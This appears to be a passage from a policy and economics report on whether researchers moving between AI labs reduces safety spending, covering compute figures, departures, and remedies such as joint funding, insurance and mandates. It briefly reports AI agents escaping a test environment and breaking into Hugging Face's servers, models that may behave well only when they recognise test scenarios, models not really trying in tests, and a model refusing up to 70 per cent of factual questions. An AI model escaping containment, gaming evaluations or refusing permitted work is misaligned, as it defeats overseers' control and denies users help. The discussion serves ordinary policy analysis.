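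If a rival ignores everything a researcher knows about safety, the first lab has little reason to cut its safety spending. In the two-lab model, unused know-how neither wins the rival customers nor makes it safer, so the first lab loses only an employee. A rival that uses part of the know-how is a bigger threat. The deception researcher may know how to get the best performance out of a model, because a test is useless if the model isn't really trying. The rival could use those methods to improve its products and never run a deception test. The first lab would then lose customers without gaining a safer rival, which would give it good reason to spend less on such research. Almost no safety know-how would have spread to make up for the cut. Premise 5 is most likely to be true of research like this.

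## What labs spend on safety, and what moves with safety researchers

No frontier lab regularly reports what it spends on safety. Only Anthropic appears to have published a detailed figure in 2026, and that figure covers a single week.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Safety made up about 12 per cent of the research that AI itself carried out.

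Anthropic called the figure conservative because it used a narrow definition of safety research. It excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power used to run its safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers. The company added that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort. For example, a researcher can spend a week reading transcripts and use very little computing power.

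The definition makes the figure less useful for testing conclusion A. If departures make labs cut any safety research, the first cuts should be to work that also improves the product, and Anthropic's 6 per cent would not reflect those cuts. The deception project is close to the limit of what the definition covers, so it might not count either.

The 6 per cent is a large sum of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gan calculated from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on uses other than serving paying customers, including research, free users and internal use. If research and development took 70 per cent of the third-quarter total, and safety took 6 per cent of that, Anthropic spent about $420 million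 on computing for safety research in three months, nearly as much as the $433 million it spent on all its computing in 2023.

Safety's share of a lab's computing power in one week may be a poor guide to its share over the rest of the quarter. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing power in a normal week and all other research uses 94. If the lab starts a training run that needs another 50 units, safety's share falls to 4 per cent, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

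### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these don't separate safety from other research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* described OpenAI's internal projects struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits in early 2026. That may well have affected safety projects, though the article was about long-term research in general.

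Job advertisements could give a rough idea of what share of a lab's staff work on safety. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise, which anyone could sort into safety and other roles, but it does not cover Google DeepMind. Advertisements are also misleading when people leave, because a lab that loses five safety researchers may advertise five safety jobs just when its safety team is smallest.

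In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. It set up a Superalignment team to do the work, then disbanded it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People close to the team told reporters that it never received anything near the promised amount.

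The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, starting from 1 unit in the first year, the lab would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. If the 2023 supply continued to provide 1 unit a year, the promised 20 per cent would be 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total, which is 2 per cent of 40. In the fourth year, it would be less than 1 per cent of the computing power the lab used.

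### Why counting papers misleads

Labs rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so several people have counted their safety publications instead. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them by subject.

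Thirty-one of the papers were about better ways of training models on human feedback. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. Ten dealt with robustness to unusual inputs, and nine with tests for dangerous capabilities. Only three were about making models honest, the deception researcher's field, and none was about controlling models that their developers don't trust.

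Training on human feedback also makes models more useful to customers, which is probably why the companies did so much of it. But it is odd that they published most in the area where rivals had the most to gain from reading their work. Either they were less worried about rivals than premise 4 suggests, or they kept their best methods secret. A count of papers can't show which.

Delaney and colleagues discussed this limit. Companies may hold back safety research that would help competitors build better models, and sometimes nobody bothers to write a paper. They therefore considered how each kind of research could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected three neglected areas to stay unattractive to companies: deliberately building small models that misbehave in order to study them, the risks of AI systems interacting with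 one another, and designs that are safe from the start.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke estimated how much of the same three labs' published work is about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke because the company has the strongest reputation for safety.

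Readers who replied to Finke gave good reasons to distrust all three trends. One pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate website that Finke had not searched. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes safety look like a small part of its work. The same reader said that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke agreed that the first point called for a new version, and had already warned that a blog post at one lab is not equivalent to a paper at another.

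The last reply is the most damaging, because safety's share of a lab's papers can rise without any change in its research. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, ten of them on safety. It publishes eight of the safety projects and eight of the other ninety, so half of its papers are about safety. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes only four of the other ninety, while still publishing eight on safety, safety's share rises to two thirds.

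Paper counts are also a poor measure of what a lab loses when a researcher leaves, because the know-how it loses is mostly unpublished.

### What more safety research might achieve

Whether 6 per cent is too little depends on what a larger share would achieve. In 2024 a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That figure was a judgement about priorities, whereas Gan tried to calculate what extra computing power would achieve.

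Gan's model follows one lab through an 18-month takeoff. The lab begins with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the lab takes enough from customers to raise safety's share to 14.8 per cent, the chance falls to 57.7 per cent. If it uses the same budget mostly at the start, when safety gets more than a third of all computing power, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Safety knowledge gained early protects the lab for longer, and taking computing power from customers early hurts them less because the models are weaker then. Either plan deprives customers of about as much service as they would get in two months of the takeoff.

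Gan's shares are fractions of all computing power, while Anthropic's is a fraction of research alone. The table puts them on the same footing.

| Figure | As stated | Share of research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% of research computing | 6% |
| OpenAI's 2023 promise, averaged over four years | About 2% of all computing | 3–4% |
| Gan's starting point | 5% of all computing | 9% |
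| Gan's larger share | 14.8% of all computing | 23% |
| The scientists' call in 2024 | A third of research budgets | 33%, if computing follows budgets |

Anthropic's 6 per cent is therefore below even Gan's starting point, though a broader definition of safety work might close the gap.

The gains in Gan's model depend on untested judgements. The 75 per cent and the 18 months are scenario figures that Gan also used for the race between three labs. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent, which makes the research very productive. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as AI systems improve, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. When Gan started from a 25 per cent risk instead, the front-loaded plan cut it to 14 per cent.

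In Gan's model, the lab has no aims of its own. A regulator chooses how it divides its computing power, so the result is a version of what would be best for society. It suggests that labs should do more safety research but doesn't explain why they don't.

One part of the model does bear on departures. Half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the lab also learns from studying models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If safety's share changes from 5 per cent to *s*, the speed of learning is multiplied by

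½ + ½√(*s*/5)

Raising the share to 14.8 per cent almost triples the computing power but speeds up learning by only 36 per cent. Diminishing returns also limit the effect of a cut. Shi's figures suggested that mobility might reduce research spending by about 11 per cent. Cutting safety computing by that much would slow a lab's learning by only about 3 per cent, and new hires from a rival would need to bring very little knowledge to make up for it.

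This makes conclusion B harder to defend than the earlier examples did, because they assumed that know-how falls in proportion to spending. But the square root is Gan's assumption, and it applies only to computing power. A lab that is short of people would lose more than 3 per cent of its learning if it stopped hiring safety researchers because they might leave.

### Who leaves, and for where

The most widely quoted figures on departures come from a study by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent.

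These numbers describe engineers in general, and safety researchers may behave differently. The ratios also look better for whichever company is growing fastest, because it hires more people from everywhere. Still, Anthropic kept slightly more of its people than DeepMind did, even though DeepMind can delay some of its London staff with non-competes and Anthropic's mostly Californian staff can leave whenever they like.

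Some of them may have stayed because of its safety research. Nolan thought that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some leading engineers, and Delaney and colleagues listed recruitment among the benefits of a good safety reputation. Researchers who can leave may go to a lab that funds more safety work, so each lab has a reason to spend on safety to keep staff who care about it. If enough researchers care about safety, their freedom to move raises safety spending, an effect that the two-lab model leaves out.

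Money may weaken the effect. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Amodei had expressed concern about people joining Anthropic for the pay instead of the mission. The article also gave examples of how freely senior researchers moved in 2026, though neither of these two works on safety. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes, left Google for Anthropic.

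Safety staff have also been leaving, and not always for competitors. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in July that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave, and that several former colleagues had already gone to Anthropic. A lab that loses a researcher to a university or a charity gives no competitor an advantage.

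### What travelled with them

Individual careers show more than the totals do, though they can't show how common each pattern is.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers. According to Fortune (2025), they worried, among other things, that the company was putting commercial success before safety. He founded Anthropic the following year. Much of what the group knew was already public. OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, in January 2020. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, had described training on human feedback in 2017.

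But no paper explains how to run an enormous training project without wasting most of the money, and a group that had done it together could take that experience with it. That know-how is mainly about capability, and it helped to create Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI. OpenAI still had the safety methods. In early 2022 it published InstructGPT, a precursor to ChatGPT trained on human feedback. Anthropic published similar work a few weeks later, so both labs were using a method that might otherwise have stayed in one.

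Chris Olah has pursued the same line of research at three employers. At Google he published methods for visualizing what individual units in an image-recognition network respond to. At OpenAI he and his colleagues traced small groups of connected units, which they called circuits, that detect things such as curves and dogs' heads. At Anthropic his team turned to language models and published its first major paper on them in 2021. His research programme moved with him, and so did his judgement about which odd patterns in a network are worth following up.

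Other labs could use Olah's results without hiring him. In October 2023 his team showed how to separate a small language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people could interpret. Within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published work using the same technique. DeepMind had some help from Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic and co-authored the 2021 paper, and who went on to lead interpretability research at DeepMind. We can't say how much DeepMind learned from Nanda and how much from the papers. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability was safer to publish than most safety work, so departures probably matter less for interpretability than for other safety fields.

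Jan Leike's move seems to have transferred safety work from OpenAI to Anthropic more than it duplicated it. He joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI, to work on three subjects, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. These were scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves; weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one; and using AI to do safety research. OpenAI had published its paper on weak-to-strong generalisation five months earlier, so any lab could have taken up that subject.

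Anthropic gained someone who wanted to pursue these ideas and could attract others to do the same, while OpenAI lost its Superalignment team. In models of learning by hiring, the first firm keeps its knowledge after someone leaves. OpenAI did keep the papers and the code, but a method is of little use to a lab that has disbanded the team working on it. If the same amount of research simply happens at a different company, departures have not spread knowledge between labs.

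Leike's case also reverses the order of events in conclusion A. He left after a disagreement about priorities, saying that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Low spending on safety seems to have caused his departure, and the same was partly true of Anthropic's founders. A comparison of labs would therefore find lower safety spending at those with more departures, even if the departures hadn't caused it.

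Some of Leike's former colleagues moved more than once. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and left after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left OpenAI in November 2024 and joined the same start-up, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. She left the start-up in 2026, and Axios cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. A lab may therefore regain a safety researcher whose training it paid for, but perhaps for other work.

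In 2026 researchers moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team after three years at OpenAI, where she founded a team that set out how its models should behave. She had spent the previous year on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Her team also helped develop rule-based rewards, a method OpenAI has published for training models against written rules.

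Vallone's later work better illustrates know-how that only a person can carry. It had few precedents, and much of it is judging whether a particular reply would help or harm someone in distress. Families have sued over the deaths of people who had talked to chatbots, and the US Senate has held hearings. Customers and regulators would notice a failure at any lab, so both sides of premise 4 apply. Anthropic may win business if its models handle these conversations better, and OpenAI may benefit if fewer tragedies mean fewer new restrictions on all chatbots.

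The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that around the same time, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks. OpenAI had moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024. Scandinaro presumably knows how Anthropic decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. But OpenAI had known the outline of that process long before the hire, because Anthropic published its policy for such decisions in September 2023. OpenAI published its own policy three months later, and Finke notes that some critics consider it derivative.

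A growing share of the work may not depend on any one person. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. When an AI agent builds the deception tests, the record of every failed attempt stays in the lab's files, so less of the know-how leaves with the researcher. This weakens premise 1. But a researcher who remembers which approach worked could have a rival's agents rebuild the tests in days, which increases the lab's loss from each departure.

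### What would show an effect

None of these cases shows what the labs would have spent if nobody could leave. Finding that out requires comparing staff who can leave freely with staff who can't.

Google DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers in London wait before joining a rival, while those in California can join one at once. If conclusion A is true, DeepMind should be more willing to fund safety research in London than in California, at least the kind that rivals would use to win customers. If safety took 9 per cent of research computing in London and 6 per cent in California, the restrictions might be the reason, but DeepMind also began in London and may have built its safety teams there for that reason.

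A change in non-compete law would help separate the two explanations. If Britain limits non-competes and safety's share in London falls from 9 to 8 per cent while California's stays at 6, the reform probably explains the drop. Washington State's ban in 2027 will offer a similar test at Microsoft and Amazon, which also have staff in California. OpenAI and Anthropic can't be tested this way in California, where the law has not changed.

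Even with better data, comparing offices could miss a real effect, because labs move computing power between offices easily and may set one safety budget for the whole company. If DeepMind could no longer hold on to its London staff, it might cut safety research in both places by the same amount, and the comparison would show no effect. The test works only for decisions that each office makes separately, such as whom to hire.

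Another approach is to compare one lab's safety spending before and after a wave of departures, such as the one at OpenAI in 2024. Spending will fall at first because fewer people are there to use the money. If a team of 40 loses ten members, spending could fall by a quarter without any change in the lab's incentives, so the useful measure is whether the lab rebuilds the team over the next year or two.

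Comparing where departing researchers go gives a sharper test. A lab that loses ten safety researchers to universities has as many vacancies as one that loses ten to competitors, but only the second loss strengthens a rival. If labs rebuild more slowly after losing people to competitors, a likely reason is that those people took know-how with them to a rival. Acemoglu and Pischke used a similar idea when they compared German apprentices who left for the army with those who left for other reasons.

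The departures would also have to begin for some reason other than a dispute about safety. Meta's very large offers in 2025 might qualify, because they came from outside and reached some teams more than others. A stock-market listing might too, since staff who can sell their shares find it cheaper to leave. But both events also change how much money labs have or need, which affects safety budgets directly. A study would need to compare teams within the same lab, which share its finances but received different offers.

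Any of these tests should separate safety work that customers notice from work on rare catastrophes. The two-lab model predicts that mobility will reduce spending on the first kind and may increase spending on the second, so a lab might cut its spending on training methods by a tenth, spend more on preventing loss of control and report the same total.

The published data are far from sufficient for these tests. Anthropic has published data for one week, OpenAI and DeepMind have published nothing comparable, and SignalFire's ratios don't identify safety staff. Safety's share of research computing power can also mislead when labs are growing this fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling every year. If safety's share fell from 6 to 5 per cent while total research computing power quadrupled, safety research would still get more than three times as much as before.

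Better records are technically possible. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab log the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every job it runs, then publish the totals and let auditors check them. They argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a lab were trying to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown, such as their example of capability research falling from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. But if the error is a share of all compute, it would be as large as all of Anthropic's safety research.

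Their scheme also sorts work into capability research and everything else, so it doesn't separate out safety research. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to its internal data, who could repeat the July measurement every quarter using the same definition. To test conclusion A, they would also need to record how many safety researchers left each quarter, what those researchers had worked on and who hired them.

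## Ways to pay for safety know-how that others will use

Labs and governments can try to keep departures from reducing safety spending without knowing exactly how large the reduction is. A lab can make its researchers less likely to leave, limit what each of them knows, or give the know-how away so that there is nothing left to take. Labs can also share the cost of safety research, and governments can require labs to do it.

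### Holding on to people

Labs already try hard to weaken premise 2, that researchers can and do leave, mainly by giving them shares that vest over several years. Suppose that $4 million of the deception project's $10 million cost is shares for the researcher, vesting evenly over four years. A researcher who leaves after the two-year project gives up half of them, so the project has cost the lab $8 million, which is what the results are worth to it. The lab breaks even on a project it would otherwise have refused. The researcher may still leave, because the know-how is worth $5 million to the rival, which can replace the lost $2 million and still profit.

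The people a lab most wants to keep are the best placed to refuse such terms. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most elite researchers has won them favourable vesting schedules as well as very high pay. Labs can also misuse shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. Such a clause is most likely to silence safety researchers who have seen careless work.

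Garden leave and non-competes may only delay a move, and the delay wastes research time. If 45 of 300 safety specialists changed employer each year and each waited six months, the field would lose about 22 years of work annually, or 7.5 per cent of its capacity. Non-competes are also void in California, and in Shi's model the best limit on their length elsewhere is about six weeks.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. If that is right, a lab could keep safety researchers by funding their work properly. Jan Leike left OpenAI over its priorities, so giving his team more computing power might have done more to keep him than giving him more shares.

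Labs could go further and agree not to recruit from one another, but in the United States this is illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, including agreements between employers not to compete for workers. A pact between two labs would divide the labour market between them, and their researchers would lose the rival offers that raise their pay. Courts condemn such an agreement, when it stands alone, without asking whether it had any benefits. A lab may still decide on its own not to recruit from a competitor.

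In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, alleging that pairs of them had agreed not to cold-call each other's staff. The agreements covered every kind of job and were not needed for any joint project between the companies. The six companies settled at once, paying no fine but promising not to make such agreements for five years. Their staff then sued for lost pay, and a class of about 64,000 people won settlements totaling $435 million from these companies and Lucasfilm.

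An agreement limited to safety researchers would have the same legal problem. It would also lower their pay, which would discourage people from entering the field, and it would stop know-how from spreading. But the law allows narrower promises that a genuine collaboration needs. If two labs lent staff to a joint testing project, they could probably agree not to recruit each other's participants while it lasted.

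Transfer fees like those in football would address premise 3 by making the hiring lab pay the researcher's previous lab. There are few enough frontier labs that they could agree on a scale of fees. But each fee would make a researcher more expensive to hire, so a court might well treat the scale as an agreement to hold down pay.

### Keeping secrets

A lab can weaken premise 1 by dividing up information so that nobody knows much of it. In the earlier example of a ten-person team, any member could take the whole result to a rival. If one group writes the deception scenarios, another builds the scoring and neither sees the other's work, the rival has to hire from both groups. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly began limiting discussion of some projects to staff cleared to know about them.

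This hinders safety research, because a researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people may need to know how another team trained it. Safety staff also work with outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to police that contact.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, with Korbak as METR's technical contact.

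OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that they were not dismissed for speaking out on safety (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

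Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

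Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a press report about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without the details that OpenAI withheld. If the policies were clear, OpenAI had reason to enforce them, since some of what safety staff know would be valuable to a rival. If the policies were unclear, the remaining staff have to guess what they may share, and cautious people will share less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Under Californian law, the dismissed researchers could take what they know to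 a competitor at once, though they would still have to keep OpenAI's secrets.

Anthropic and METR agreed on rules for confidential information in a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

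The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied that the information was also highly commercially sensitive, and declined to show the committee the full version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is a good one if faster rivals make a catastrophe more likely, as they do in Gan's model of the race. But the redactions would also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. The redacted evidence is also useful for safety, because a government would want it to judge how quickly AI is automating AI research.

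### Giving it away

Once a lab publishes a safety method, rivals don't need to hire its researchers to learn the method, though the researchers may still be worth hiring for skills that aren't written down. Departures no longer threaten the lab's exclusive use of the method, which it gave up by publishing. But publication doesn't give the lab a reason to pay for the research.

The table compares spending in the two-lab model when moving researchers carry half of each lab's know-how to the other and when both labs publish everything.

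| Case | Spending, half moves | Spending, all published | Know-how at each lab, half moves | Know-how at each lab, all published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some rivalry | 10 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Fierce rivalry | 6.5 | 2 | 9.75 | 4 |
| Large shared harm | 19 | 20 | 28.5 | 40 |

Publication works very well for research that mainly reduces shared harm, such as work on loss of control. When rivalry is fierce, it cuts know-how by more than half, because each lab leaves the research to the other.

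With some rivalry, each lab's payoff rises from 70 to 96 if both publish. But if only one publishes and neither changes its spending, the one that publishes loses 20. Each would therefore keep its work to itself unless it could rely on the other to publish, which is an argument for an agreement. Labs would also gain from an agreement when rivalry is fierce, but only because they would save money on research, and the public would end up less safe. An industry pact to publish everything could then be a way of agreeing to do less research.

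Releasing a tool transfers more know-how than publishing a paper. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, software in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a third scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. A rival can use Petri to begin testing for deception without hiring anyone from Anthropic, though it still needs someone who can tell whether a scenario is convincing. Publishing test scenarios can also make them less useful. If they end up in later models' training data, those models may recognise them and behave well only when they appear.

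Labs can also test one another's models, which lets a rival learn about problems its own tests might miss without learning how the test works. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

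A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. So the two labs could cooperate on safety testing during a commercial dispute, probably because a lab learns much less from access to a rival's finished model than from access to the people who built it.

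### Paying jointly

Premise 3 is false if all the labs that might later hire a researcher have helped to pay for the research. The closest existing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent research through its AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, part of it from charities. If Anthropic spent about $420 million on computing for safety research in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated earlier, the fund's starting budget would have paid for about two days of it.

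Since March 2025 the Forum's members have also had an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that very few details of how it works are public. The agreement spreads what members already know but doesn't pay them to find out more.

Felstead argued that direct partnerships between labs could go further, for example by pooling computing power for safety work or building models together for safety tests. Labs hesitate partly because competition law might treat cooperation between rivals as collusion, and Felstead thought even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to say what the law allowed. That year the American competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

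Felstead proposed legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research. Under a 1984 American law, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against the harm to competition, and companies that register the venture with the government face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit.

American chipmakers cooperated in this way in 1987, when 14 of them formed Sematech, a research consortium to which the federal government contributed about $100 million a year. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that membership led the firms to cut their total research spending by about $300 million, which they interpreted as a sign that the firms had stopped duplicating one another's work. If AI labs pooled their safety research, they might also spend less while having more know-how to use. A lower safety budget would then be weak evidence that they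 were underinvesting.

Public grants spread the cost even more widely. A grant of slightly more than $2 million would make the hypothetical deception project worth funding even if the researcher left, and the public would gain $20 million. The government could require publication, but it would then have to cover what the lab loses by publishing. It would also struggle to tell which projects a lab would have funded anyway, and might pay for many of those.

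Grants to outside researchers avoid that problem, and their results are usually public. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. But grants are least able to replace training that only labs can give.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. Each lab would pay premiums, and the insurer could monitor the labs, charge riskier ones more and fund safety research itself.

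Suppose the mutual covers four labs, and a deception test that costs $10 million to build would lower the expected claims from each by $4 million. No lab would pay for the test alone, but the mutual would, because it would save $16 million. The mutual loses nothing if the researcher who built the test moves from one member to another. A competing insurer would benefit from the research without paying for it, which is also a reason to have only one insurer.

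Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by a single company to cover its own risks. Such an insurer would gain only from making its owner safer, so it would have the same reason to underspend on safety research as a lab does.

There is good evidence that insurers sometimes fund safety research that everyone can use. American car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But car insurers have decades of claims to learn from, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Trout also acknowledged cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for the damage. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limits, and the largest catastrophes could well exceed any limit. Trout works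 for a company in the AI insurance business, though it didn't fund the research.

### Requiring it

A government could make labs devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. Labs then couldn't respond to departures by cutting that research, even though all the premises would still hold. In the example where two labs each cut back from ten safety projects to eight, each ended up with the know-how from 12. If a rule had kept them at ten, each would have had the know-how from 15. A minimum share therefore works best where researchers are free to move.

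Gan estimated that, in a scenario where three labs race, requiring each to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Coordinating the labs' pace would lower it far more, even if they spent only 5 per cent on safety. The requirement achieves so little by itself partly because the labs go on racing and, under Gan's formula, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 per cent makes safety learning only about 62 per cent faster.

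Any such rule would need a definition of safety research. Dean and Larsen propose logging computing jobs to verify a slowdown. They would count work as capability research if it improved capability at all, even if it also improved safety. In one of their illustrations, capability research takes 64 per cent of a lab's computing power and other research takes 4 per cent. Their strict definition makes sense for a slowdown because it stops a lab from continuing capability research under another name.

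The same line would cause trouble in a rule about minimum safety spending. The deception project might not count, because it also improves the product, so labs would have a reason to replace such projects with ones that have no commercial use. A looser definition would let labs count training on human feedback that they would do anyway. Under either definition, a rule about chips would do nothing for safety work that mainly needs people.

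Dean and Larsen suggest that labs could publish their figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. The descriptions would make it harder to pass off other work as safety research, but rivals would also learn from them which projects to copy and whose staff to hire.

So far, the American government has preferred voluntary commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for four layers of checks on frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company's own controls come first, and an internal team checks that they work. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment. Finally, a board committee independent of management receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

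President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It sets no minimum for safety spending and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan concluded that the accord won't slow the race, though its audits may reduce risk by making labs take more care.

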